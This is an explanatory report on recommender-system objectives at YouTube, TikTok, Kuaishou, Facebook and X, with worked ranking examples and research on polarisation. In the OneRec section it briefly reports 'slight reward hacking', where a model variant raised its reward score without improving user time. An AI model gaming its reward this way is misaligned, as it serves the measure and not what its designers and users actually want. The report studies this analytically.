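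A second video with a misleading thumbnail might get 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but viewers leave within half a minute. A model trained on clicks would rank it above the first video because its click rate is 10% rather than 2%. Under the weighted loss, its odds are at most 50 minutes watched divided by 900 impressions without a click, or 0.056, so it ranks below the first video. On past data, Covington and colleagues found that weighting all impressions equally raised their watch-time error measure by 4.1%.

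The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common, because the odds equal the true mean divided by (1 − click rate). Suppose one video is clicked on 20% of impressions and watched for an average of 5 minutes per click, while another is clicked on 5% and watched for 22. The second has the higher mean watch time per impression, 1.1 minutes against 1.0, but the first has the higher odds, 1.25 against 1.16. Also counting each clicked impression as an unclicked one with a weight of 1 would remove the error, because the denominator of the odds would then be *N*.

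This target is also narrower than the one YouTube announced in 2012, because it counts only the minutes spent on the video the user clicked, not the rest of the session.

### Surveys, likes and dismissals

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. To explain why watch time was not enough, Goodrow gives the example of someone staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

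YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. For everyone else, a model predicts the rating, and YouTube checks its predictions against real ratings kept out of the training. Suppose the model expects a viewer to spend 8 minutes on one video, with a 30% chance of a high rating, and 5 minutes on another, with a 60% chance. Multiplying the minutes by the chance gives 2.4 valued minutes for the first video and 3.0 for the second, so the second scores higher despite the shorter viewing time.

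By 2019 YouTube researchers had described a ranking model that predicts engagement and satisfaction separately, as KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains. Some predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether the viewer will like the video, and others are quantities, such as the rating they would give. Engineers manually set the weights that combine these predictions into a ranking score. YouTube has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how many extra minutes of predicted viewing make up for a poor predicted rating.

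A creator asked whether watching half of a five-minute video was better than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one, and Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying. Satisfaction came second only to "responsibility", by which YouTube means limiting harmful or misleading videos.

Viewers can also dismiss a suggestion. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested the buttons for this with automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage. But 44% of the 300 American adults surveyed did not know the button existed.

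### Language models at YouTube

According to Google's current help page, YouTube's recommendation system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The signals the page lists include what people watch and for how long, what they ignore or dismiss, and their likes, comments and survey answers. YouTube's *Recommendations* adds the channel's reputation and the judgement of outside evaluators.

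The method has changed more than these goals. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's language model Gemini that now helps to pick candidate videos on YouTube. A language model has a limited vocabulary and YouTube has billions of videos, so the engineers describe each video with a short sequence of code words, which starts broad and gets more specific. Videos that people often watch together get similar codes.

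They then train Gemini on a mixture of watch histories and descriptions of videos, so that it learns what the codes mean. In the last stage, the model reads a viewer's recent history and generates the code of the next video. More than 95% of the codes it produces match a real video.

The training target for that last stage is a video that the viewer clicked:

loss = −*r*(*u*, *v*) × Σ ln P(next code word | viewer's context and history, earlier code words)

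Here *r* is what He and colleagues call a "handcrafted reward signal" for user *u*'s click on video *v*. Like the minutes in the 2016 loss, it makes some clicks count for more than others. In practice, the engineers save computing by choosing training examples according to *r* and then weighting them equally. They mention engagement and satisfaction signals but do not give the formula for *r*. Google's staff still define what counts as a good recommendation by designing this number.

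PLUM spread its recommendations over 2.6 times as many long-form videos as the best existing model for finding candidates, and 13 times as many Shorts, YouTube's short clips. People clicked on its long-form suggestions 42% more often and watched a 32% larger fraction of each, but spent 28% fewer minutes per view. This suggests that it picked shorter videos. In a live test, He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to the pool and compared the result with giving the old model the same number of extra places. With PLUM, YouTube's satisfaction measure rose by 0.06% for long-form videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

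### TikTok's reported formula

In December 2021 the New York Times described an internal TikTok document called "TikTok Algo 101", whose authenticity the company confirmed. Gizmodo reproduces the formula:

score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

The report did not define the letters. The most natural reading is that each *P* is the predicted probability of an outcome, *E* is the expected playing time and each *V* is the value TikTok gives to the corresponding outcome. On that reading, the formula is a weighted sum of the usual kind. The document described the formula as highly simplified.

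The values for the example below are invented, with 1 for a like, a comment and a play.

| | 15-second clip | 60-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a play | 90% | 70% |
| Expected playing time | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| **Score if a second is worth 0.1** | **2.22** | **2.75** |
| **Score if a second is worth 0.02** | **1.26** | **1.15** |

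Viewers are more likely to play, like and comment on the short clip, and on average they watch 80% of it, compared with a third of the long one. The long clip still ranks higher when TikTok puts a high value on each second watched.

According to the document, the company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. To achieve this, TikTok had chosen to optimise retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent in the app. That aim has since drawn legal action over addictive design. The formula scores videos one at a time, but the document also included proposed limits on repetitive videos, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*.

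### Correcting for length

However much people like a ten-second clip, they can watch it for only ten seconds unless they replay it. A ten-minute video they abandon after a minute earns six times as much watch time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, document the consequence at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that showed people more and more long videos over 11 months as it tried to raise watch time.

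Training can strengthen the preference for long videos. They get larger weights under YouTube's 2016 method, and the more often a platform shows them, the more data it has to learn from. In *DVR* (2022), several models trained on watch time recommended almost no short videos.

Zhan and colleagues group viewings by video length and replace each watch time with its rank within the group. For example, 14 seconds on a 15-second clip gets a rank of 0.9 if it is longer than 90% of the viewings in its group, while 20 seconds on a one-minute clip gets 0.4 if it is longer than only 40%. One model is trained to predict these ranks for videos of every length. The system then converts each predicted rank back into seconds, using the distribution of watch times in the video's group, and sorts the videos by this predicted watch time.

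Because of the conversion, the method ranks a long video above a short one even if a viewer would probably reach the 70th percentile for both. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because people spend more time on longer videos. They want to stop length from distorting what the model learns about a viewer's interests.

With 30 groups, the model put two randomly chosen viewings in the right order about 71.5% of the time, against 68.4% for a model that predicted seconds directly. With 100 groups, accuracy fell again because each group had less data. In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, with more than 15 million users in each version, the new method, which corrects for video length, raised total watch time by 0.75%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test does not show that people liked the videos better.

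One weakness of the rank is that it gives the same high label to everyone who finishes a clip. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that people who finish a video differ in how often they like it or give other explicit feedback. It proposes estimating how long each person would have kept watching if the video had been longer.

### OneRec: a recommender trained on a reward

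Kuaishou has since tried to replace the usual stages of filtering and scoring with one model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that, like PLUM, generates the code words of the next video. The first round of training teaches the model to predict videos that the old recommender had shown, so on its own this round would mostly teach it to imitate that recommender. In a second round, which uses reinforcement learning, the model generates up to 512 videos for a user, a reward model scores them, and training makes it more likely to generate the high-scoring ones.

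Training depends on each proposed video's reward relative to the others. If four videos get rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.17. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the last. The model becomes less likely to generate the first three for this user and more likely to generate the fourth.

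The main part of the reward is the P-Score, short for preference score. A neural network produces one number, *p*, and learns it from many labels at once, including whether the user clicked, watched for a long time and liked the video. Each label has a weight *w*:

loss = −Σ *w* [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If every viewing has all the labels, the *p* that minimises this loss is the weighted average of the user's chances of taking each action. With a weight of 1 on finishing the video and 3 on liking it, chances of 60% and 4% give *p* = (0.60 + 0.12)/4 = 0.18. Kuaishou presents the P-Score as a replacement for hand-tuned weighted sums. The score depends on detailed information about each user, but engineers still choose the weights in the loss, and so decide how much a like counts compared with a long view.

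OneRec also gets a reward for generating codes that match real videos. After reinforcement learning on preferences alone, more than half of its codes matched no video, and this second reward raised the share of valid codes to 95%. A third reward serves the company's own aims, such as limiting clips from content farms, accounts that repost and re-edit other people's videos. Kuaishou found that OneRec showed more of these clips, so it now reduces their P-Score once their share passes a set limit. This cut their exposure by 9.6% without lowering watch time.

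The choice of reward affected both watch time and the number of videos people watched. In early tests, Kuaishou rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view the video properly. With 128 candidates per request, watch time was 5.2% higher than under the old system, but people watched 15% fewer videos. Most of that fall came before reinforcement learning, when the number of videos was already down by almost 13%. A variant that scored 5.6% better on the reward added almost nothing to the time users spent in the app. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to "slight reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Switching to the P-Score raised both watch time and the number of videos people watched, compared with OneRec before reinforcement learning.

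In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, OneRec alone kept time in the app roughly the same as under the old system, but likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9% in the main app. When the reward model also picked the best of the videos OneRec suggested, time in the app rose by 0.54%, likes by 2.4% and follows by 3.2%.

Two months later the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) introduced a reward taken directly from behaviour. It compares the playing time with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length:

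*q* = (number of those viewings that were no longer than this one) / (number of those viewings)

If the user has watched 20 such videos and played 18 of them for no longer than this one, *q* is 0.9. Viewings in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, those the user marked with a dislike get −1, and all others get 0. Unlike the 2022 correction, this one doesn't convert the rank back into seconds, so a long video gets no extra reward for its length.

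Kuaishou compared this reward with the old one, using the first OneRec as the baseline. In the main app, the old reward, a model that combines many actions, raised comments by 15.5% and time spent by 0.27%. The new reward, based on playing time, raised comments by only 0.9% and time spent by 0.30%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* concludes that defining the reward differently changes the model's preferences.

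It also reports a drawback that neither reward measures. When OneRec-V2 handled all of a test group's requests, views of new videos without an audience fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in its lighter version. Designers of later systems have added other rewards, such as one for diversity in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which helped most when the system could suggest many videos at once.

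### Does YouTube lead people to extreme content?

Critics have long argued that a system trained on watch time will draw people into a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Goodrow denies that such videos hold attention better on average. He reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted sensational tabloid material. In 2019 the company began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It says that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. These are YouTube's own figures for total viewing, so they cannot show whether some viewers still move towards extremes.

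In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) studied 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. They found that people who commented on milder channels often moved on to more extreme ones, and that many who commented on far-right "alt-right" videos had started elsewhere. They also collected over 2 million recommendations in mid-2019. Among these, YouTube's channel recommendations led to alt-right channels, but its video recommendations did not. The comments don't show whether recommendations caused people to move to more extreme channels, and the recommendations collected were not personalised.

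Researchers can test personalised recommendations with automated accounts because they control everything the accounts watch. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Accounts with a partisan history got recommendations that matched it, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they kept following recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but more of them came from conspiracy and other problematic channels. Such channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36% of accounts came across them. Both figures can be true because small chances add up over many recommendations. If 2% of recommendations are problematic and independent of one another, someone who sees 20 has a one-in-three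 chance of seeing at least one problematic one.

Automated accounts follow suggestions by a fixed rule, but people can ignore them, and studies of real browsing include that choice. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the news audience, and the study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused their viewing. These viewers also tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web.

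*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) uses browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020, including the recommendations they saw. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who did not subscribe to these channels, but it did recommend them to subscribers, who may be the people most affected by them.

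Browsing records do not show what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that first copied a real person's viewing history. Some accounts then continued to copy that person, while others followed only YouTube's suggestions. On average, following the suggestions led to less partisan viewing than the people's own choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers.

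*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four randomised experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. People used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos, and the researchers made the recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. The slant had little effect on opinions about policy. But the exposure was short, and experiments of this size could miss small effects that build up over months, or large effects on very few people.

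Much of the disagreement arises because these studies measure different things. An audit can find that YouTube offers problematic videos to many accounts, a browsing study can find that few people watch them, and both can be correct. Researchers also classify channels differently. Haroon and colleagues counted the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators critical of progressive politics, as problematic, while Ribeiro and colleagues treated it as a possible gateway to the far right. Timing matters too, because most of the data on personalised recommendations date from after the 2019 changes. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that what people see emerges from users and the algorithm reacting to each other, and that researchers lack the methods and access to observe that loop in full. Outside researchers also cannot run a long randomised test on YouTube's users, although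 the company could.

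## Facebook: good means interaction between people

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the site. Its product managers switched from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family, and the company would measure success by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had slightly overvalued the time people spent on the platform and undervalued their interactions with one another.

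Mark Zuckerberg gave users' well-being as the reason for the change. He said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was less good for people than interacting with others, and he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the aim as less "consuming media in isolation". Nieman Lab reported that users would also see fewer posts from publishers and businesses because space in the feed was limited.

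Facebook also had a commercial reason to promote interaction between people. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drew on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager turned whistleblower. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established the cause of the decline, but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

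### How Facebook chose the weights

Facebook's data scientists had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes their method, drawing on an internal note from December 2017. The data scientists surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared.

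The team also studied experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting this extra feedback. The weights therefore partly reflect how strongly each kind of feedback encourages people to post again, which isn't the same as how meaningful they find it.

| Action | Points in early 2018 |
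|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult could earn as many points as a message of sympathy. Hagey and Horwitz give nearly the same scale, but put some replies to invitations at 5 points and others at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

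A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. She also said that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

The points measured success, and Facebook ordered the feed to produce as many of them as it could. In simplified form, a post's score is the number of points it can expect to earn:

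score = closeness × Σ (points for an action × probability of that action)

Suppose one friend has posted a photo of a new baby, and another has posted an article about a school dress code that people are arguing about in the comments. The probabilities below are invented, and closeness is 1 for both posts.

| | Points | Baby photo | Dress-code quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 4% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% | 6% |
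| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 2% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 5% |
| **Expected points** | | **0.80** | **1.94** |

If every action were worth one point, the photo would score 0.35 and the article 0.17. With Facebook's weights, the article scores 1.94, well ahead of the photo, and 1.50 of those points come from comments. The closeness of the people interacting can reverse the order again. If the interactions on the article would be with strangers, its score falls to 0.58 and the photo ranks first. If they would be with members of the same group, its score falls only to 0.97 and the article still ranks first.

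### What Facebook's staff found

In tests in August 2018, the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But an internal note from November 2019 lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose during 2018, so the change may not have reduced viewing time much.

The gains in use did not extend to every country. In April 2018 staff found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was combining it with more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

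Evidence about the tone of posts is weaker. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded BuzzFeed's most divisive posts. One list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a financial interest in the ranking, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

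Facebook's researchers then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The comments may not have caused the clicks, because a provocative story could attract both.

Facebook's researchers collected similar complaints from political parties in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

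These impressions come from people who had reason to blame the algorithm for their own campaigning. An ordinary A/B test could not easily check them, because a party writes the same posts for all its followers, whichever version of the feed they have. Outside figures are also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

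Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and its spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

### Tests of changes to the ranking

The ranking also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Suppose the user in the example has a 2% chance of resharing the dress-code article, and a reshare leads on average to five significant comments. Counted in full, these would add 0.02 × 5 × 30 = 3 points, more than the article earns directly.

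Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. These tests are evidence about cause, unlike the parties' complaints, because the company changed one part of the ranking and measured the effect.

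Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. In April 2020 she wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers and demoted posts that they were predicted to call bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the first version reduced objectionable content but made people open Facebook less often. Facebook adopted a weaker version, which left more of this content in the feed and did not reduce visits.

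Facebook was slower to change the weights. In December 2019 an angry reaction still counted as much as a heart or any other reaction emoji. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the value would fall to zero around October 1. Staff had also considered 0.5, but chose zero after discussing with the communications department which figure was more "externally defendable". Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

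Removing the angry reaction would not have changed the order in the example. Even if every reaction to the dress-code article were angry, its score would fall only from 1.94 to 1.64, still about twice the photo's, because comments would keep their heavy weight.

*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good at all. The employee noted that use dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off, but argued that ranking had also made friendship less meaningful. In the employee's view, people could accept anyone as a friend because the feed would hide posts that didn't interest them, and this discouraged them from sharing personal news. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

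### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, seventeen outside academics worked with staff at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, to test changes to the feed in a series of experiments. The participants were consenting adult users in the United States who joined through invitations at the top of their feeds and answered up to five surveys. The changes lasted from late September to late December.

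*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) compared the standard feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) covered another 23,000 Facebook users, some of whom got a feed with no reshared posts.

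A third experiment tested the idea that people on social media live in echo chambers, where they mostly see views like their own. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used Facebook's software to estimate the politics of users, pages and groups. For half of their 23,377 participants, the feed then demoted everything from sources on the participant's own side, including posts unrelated to politics.

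The table combines their figures for Facebook with those in Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

| | Standard feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of feed from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Time on Facebook | | much lower | about 5% lower | no significant change |

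On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People also moved some of their time to other platforms, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

Removing reshares reduced the amount of political news in the feed, including news from untrustworthy sources, but participants also knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, lead author of both this study and the chronological one, explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

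Politically neutral sources mostly replaced the demoted like-minded ones, and their share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But they were more likely than people with the standard feed to engage with the like-minded posts they did see, which offset a little of the change.

None of the three experiments found a significant change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including extremity of views and belief in false claims. The estimated effect on seven of them was 0.03 standard deviations or less (a standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure across people), and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. It found no larger effect in any subgroup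 it examined, such as people with more extreme views.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political content made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, Facebook is one of many sources of information, and opinions are hard to change during a heated campaign.

### What the null results leave open

Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over the forty years to 2020, an average of about 0.007 every three months. The margin of error in these experiments was about 0.03, so a three-month experiment would probably have missed Facebook's effect even if Facebook had been driving the entire national trend. There are other reasons to doubt that Facebook was driving the entire trend. The rise began long before social media, and many other countries where people use Facebook have had no similar rise.

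The experiments also changed the feeds of individual participants while everyone else's stayed the same. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that such a design cannot detect whether ranking changes what people post. BuzzFeed and the political parties had complained of this effect. If a Polish party wrote angrier posts to suit the ranking, users with a chronological feed saw those posts too. The researchers who tested the chronological feed accepted part of this point, noting that the algorithm still shaped the feeds of participants' friends, and so what those friends passed on. They also accepted that three months might be too short.

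Another criticism is that the chronological study did not report temporary changes to the standard feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made 63 of these "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The chronological study had, however, acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

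Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the standard feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures account for the whole 24% and affected only the standard feed, the ordinary algorithm's share would be only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). This figure is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently, their dates do not match exactly, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The correction would not change the result on attitudes.

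Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to judge its independence, found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent. He still called the studies rigorous and transparent. The academics reply that they took no money from Meta, registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over what they published. Meta could not block any result.

The direction of the change may matter as well. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them. In a later experiment on X, turning the ranking algorithm on shifted some political opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back. Years of earlier use could also have had effects that the three-month Facebook experiment could not undo, although the results were no different for people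 who had joined Facebook more recently.

### Survey signals and newer documents

Like YouTube, Facebook ranks partly by predicted survey answers, such as whether a user would call a post worth their time. The documents that Cameron and colleagues published include a launch notice for ranking political posts this way. A timeline in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a public notice about survey-based ranking under July 2020. User surveys also led Facebook to show less political content from 2021, a policy that Meta reversed in January 2025.

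In January 2026 Meta's engineers described a newer model for Reels, the company's short videos. It is trained on viewers' survey answers about how well a video matches their interests. Meta uses the model's predictions in ranking, separately from the controls that let users choose topics. The survey question is narrower than whether a post was good for the world, since a video can match someone's interests and still mislead them.

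Outsiders can now read much of the older evidence. Since October 2023, researchers and journalists have been able to search more than 800 of Haugen's documents in FBarchive, an online collection from Harvard, according to The Journalist's Resource. Lawsuits have made other documents public. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings that described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. The study tested giving up Facebook, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

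## X: good means a high weighted sum of predicted reactions

X, formerly Twitter, has two main feeds. The Following tab is chronological, while the default For You tab ranks posts from accounts a user follows together with posts from strangers. On March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the code behind the For You feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the algorithm as the kind of engagement-prediction system most large platforms use. But no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Outsiders know about the formulas at Facebook and TikTok mostly from leaked documents.

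### The 2023 formula

For each post, Twitter's model predicted the probability that the user would take each of ten actions. The ranking score was the usual weighted sum of these probabilities, with the following weights:

| Action by the user | Weight |
|---|---|
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Replies | 13.5 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
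| Opens the conversation and likes or replies | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Gives negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

*Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, gives these numbers, and the software vendor PostEverywhere lists the same ones and explains each action. Other figures still circulate for several reasons. Some early reports used weights from before Musk's time, which valued a like above a retweet and which Twitter replaced within weeks. The main code repository contains only placeholder zeros because Twitter published the working numbers in a separate repository, as ernests points out in *Engagement Weight Calculator*. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source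 algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes a reading in which a reply is worth 27 retweets. In the updated file, a reply is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.

The formula has no term for what a reply says. A reply that says "congratulations" counts as much as one that says "you are an idiot", as with long comments on Facebook. If the post's author answers, the exchange counts for even more.

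The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the formula's large penalty for negative feedback, which lets users improve their feeds by telling the system what they do not want. It also welcomed the fact that Twitter did not seem to reward pausing on a post while scrolling. People often stare at things they would never choose to share, so a system that rewards pausing will show them more of those things. The formula did reward some passive behaviour, though. A post earned 10 points if a user opened the conversation and stayed for two minutes.

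### Two posts scored by hand

Suppose the candidates for one user's feed include a photo of a rescued owl and a post calling people who recline their plane seats selfish. The probabilities below are invented, and those for the formula's other actions are set to zero.

| | Weight | Owl photo | Seat post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 4% |
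| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| **Score** | | **0.26** | **0.95** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the seat post scores more than three times as high. Replies, with or without an answer from the author, account for over 96% of the seat post's score.

If the model also predicts a 1% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the seat post, the post's score falls by 0.01 × 74 = 0.74 points to 0.21, and the photo ranks first. At 0.9%, the seat post would have stayed slightly ahead. The order therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish a 0.9% chance from a 1% chance, which is difficult for such a rare reaction.

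The published code also multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers, then called Twitter Blue, by two to four. If the owl photo's author were a subscriber with the largest boost, its score would rise to 1.05 and beat the seat post even without the negative feedback. Reach also depends on which other posts are competing for the same places and on how people react, so a fourfold score doesn't mean four times as many readers. But the boost made the ranking depend partly on a commercial choice unrelated to how a reader would react.

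### The 2026 code

Musk promised in January 2026 to publish a new version of the algorithm within a week and to update it every four weeks. The code appeared on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that the release lacked what outsiders would need to understand how X works. A fuller release on May 15 included a version of the ranking software that people could run.

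The new system sorts posts with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the official description of the code by xAI, Musk's AI company, says that the engineers adapted this network from Grok-1, an earlier xAI language model. The 2023 system relied on hundreds of hand-designed inputs, such as a measure of how strongly two users are connected. The May documentation, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, says "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The transformer instead learns from what each user did with earlier posts.

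This changed how X makes its predictions, but the ranking still uses a weighted sum. The January and May code predicted about 15 to 19 actions but left out the weights. X published the weights on August 13, 2026, according to the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026).

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) has the fullest list of the August weights, and Social Media Today reports rounded versions of the same main values.

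| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to the post | 20 |
| Replies, quotes the post or sends it in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares it through the phone's own menu | 2 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second spent viewing | 0.004 |
| Opens the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
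| Presses "not interested" | −43.2 |
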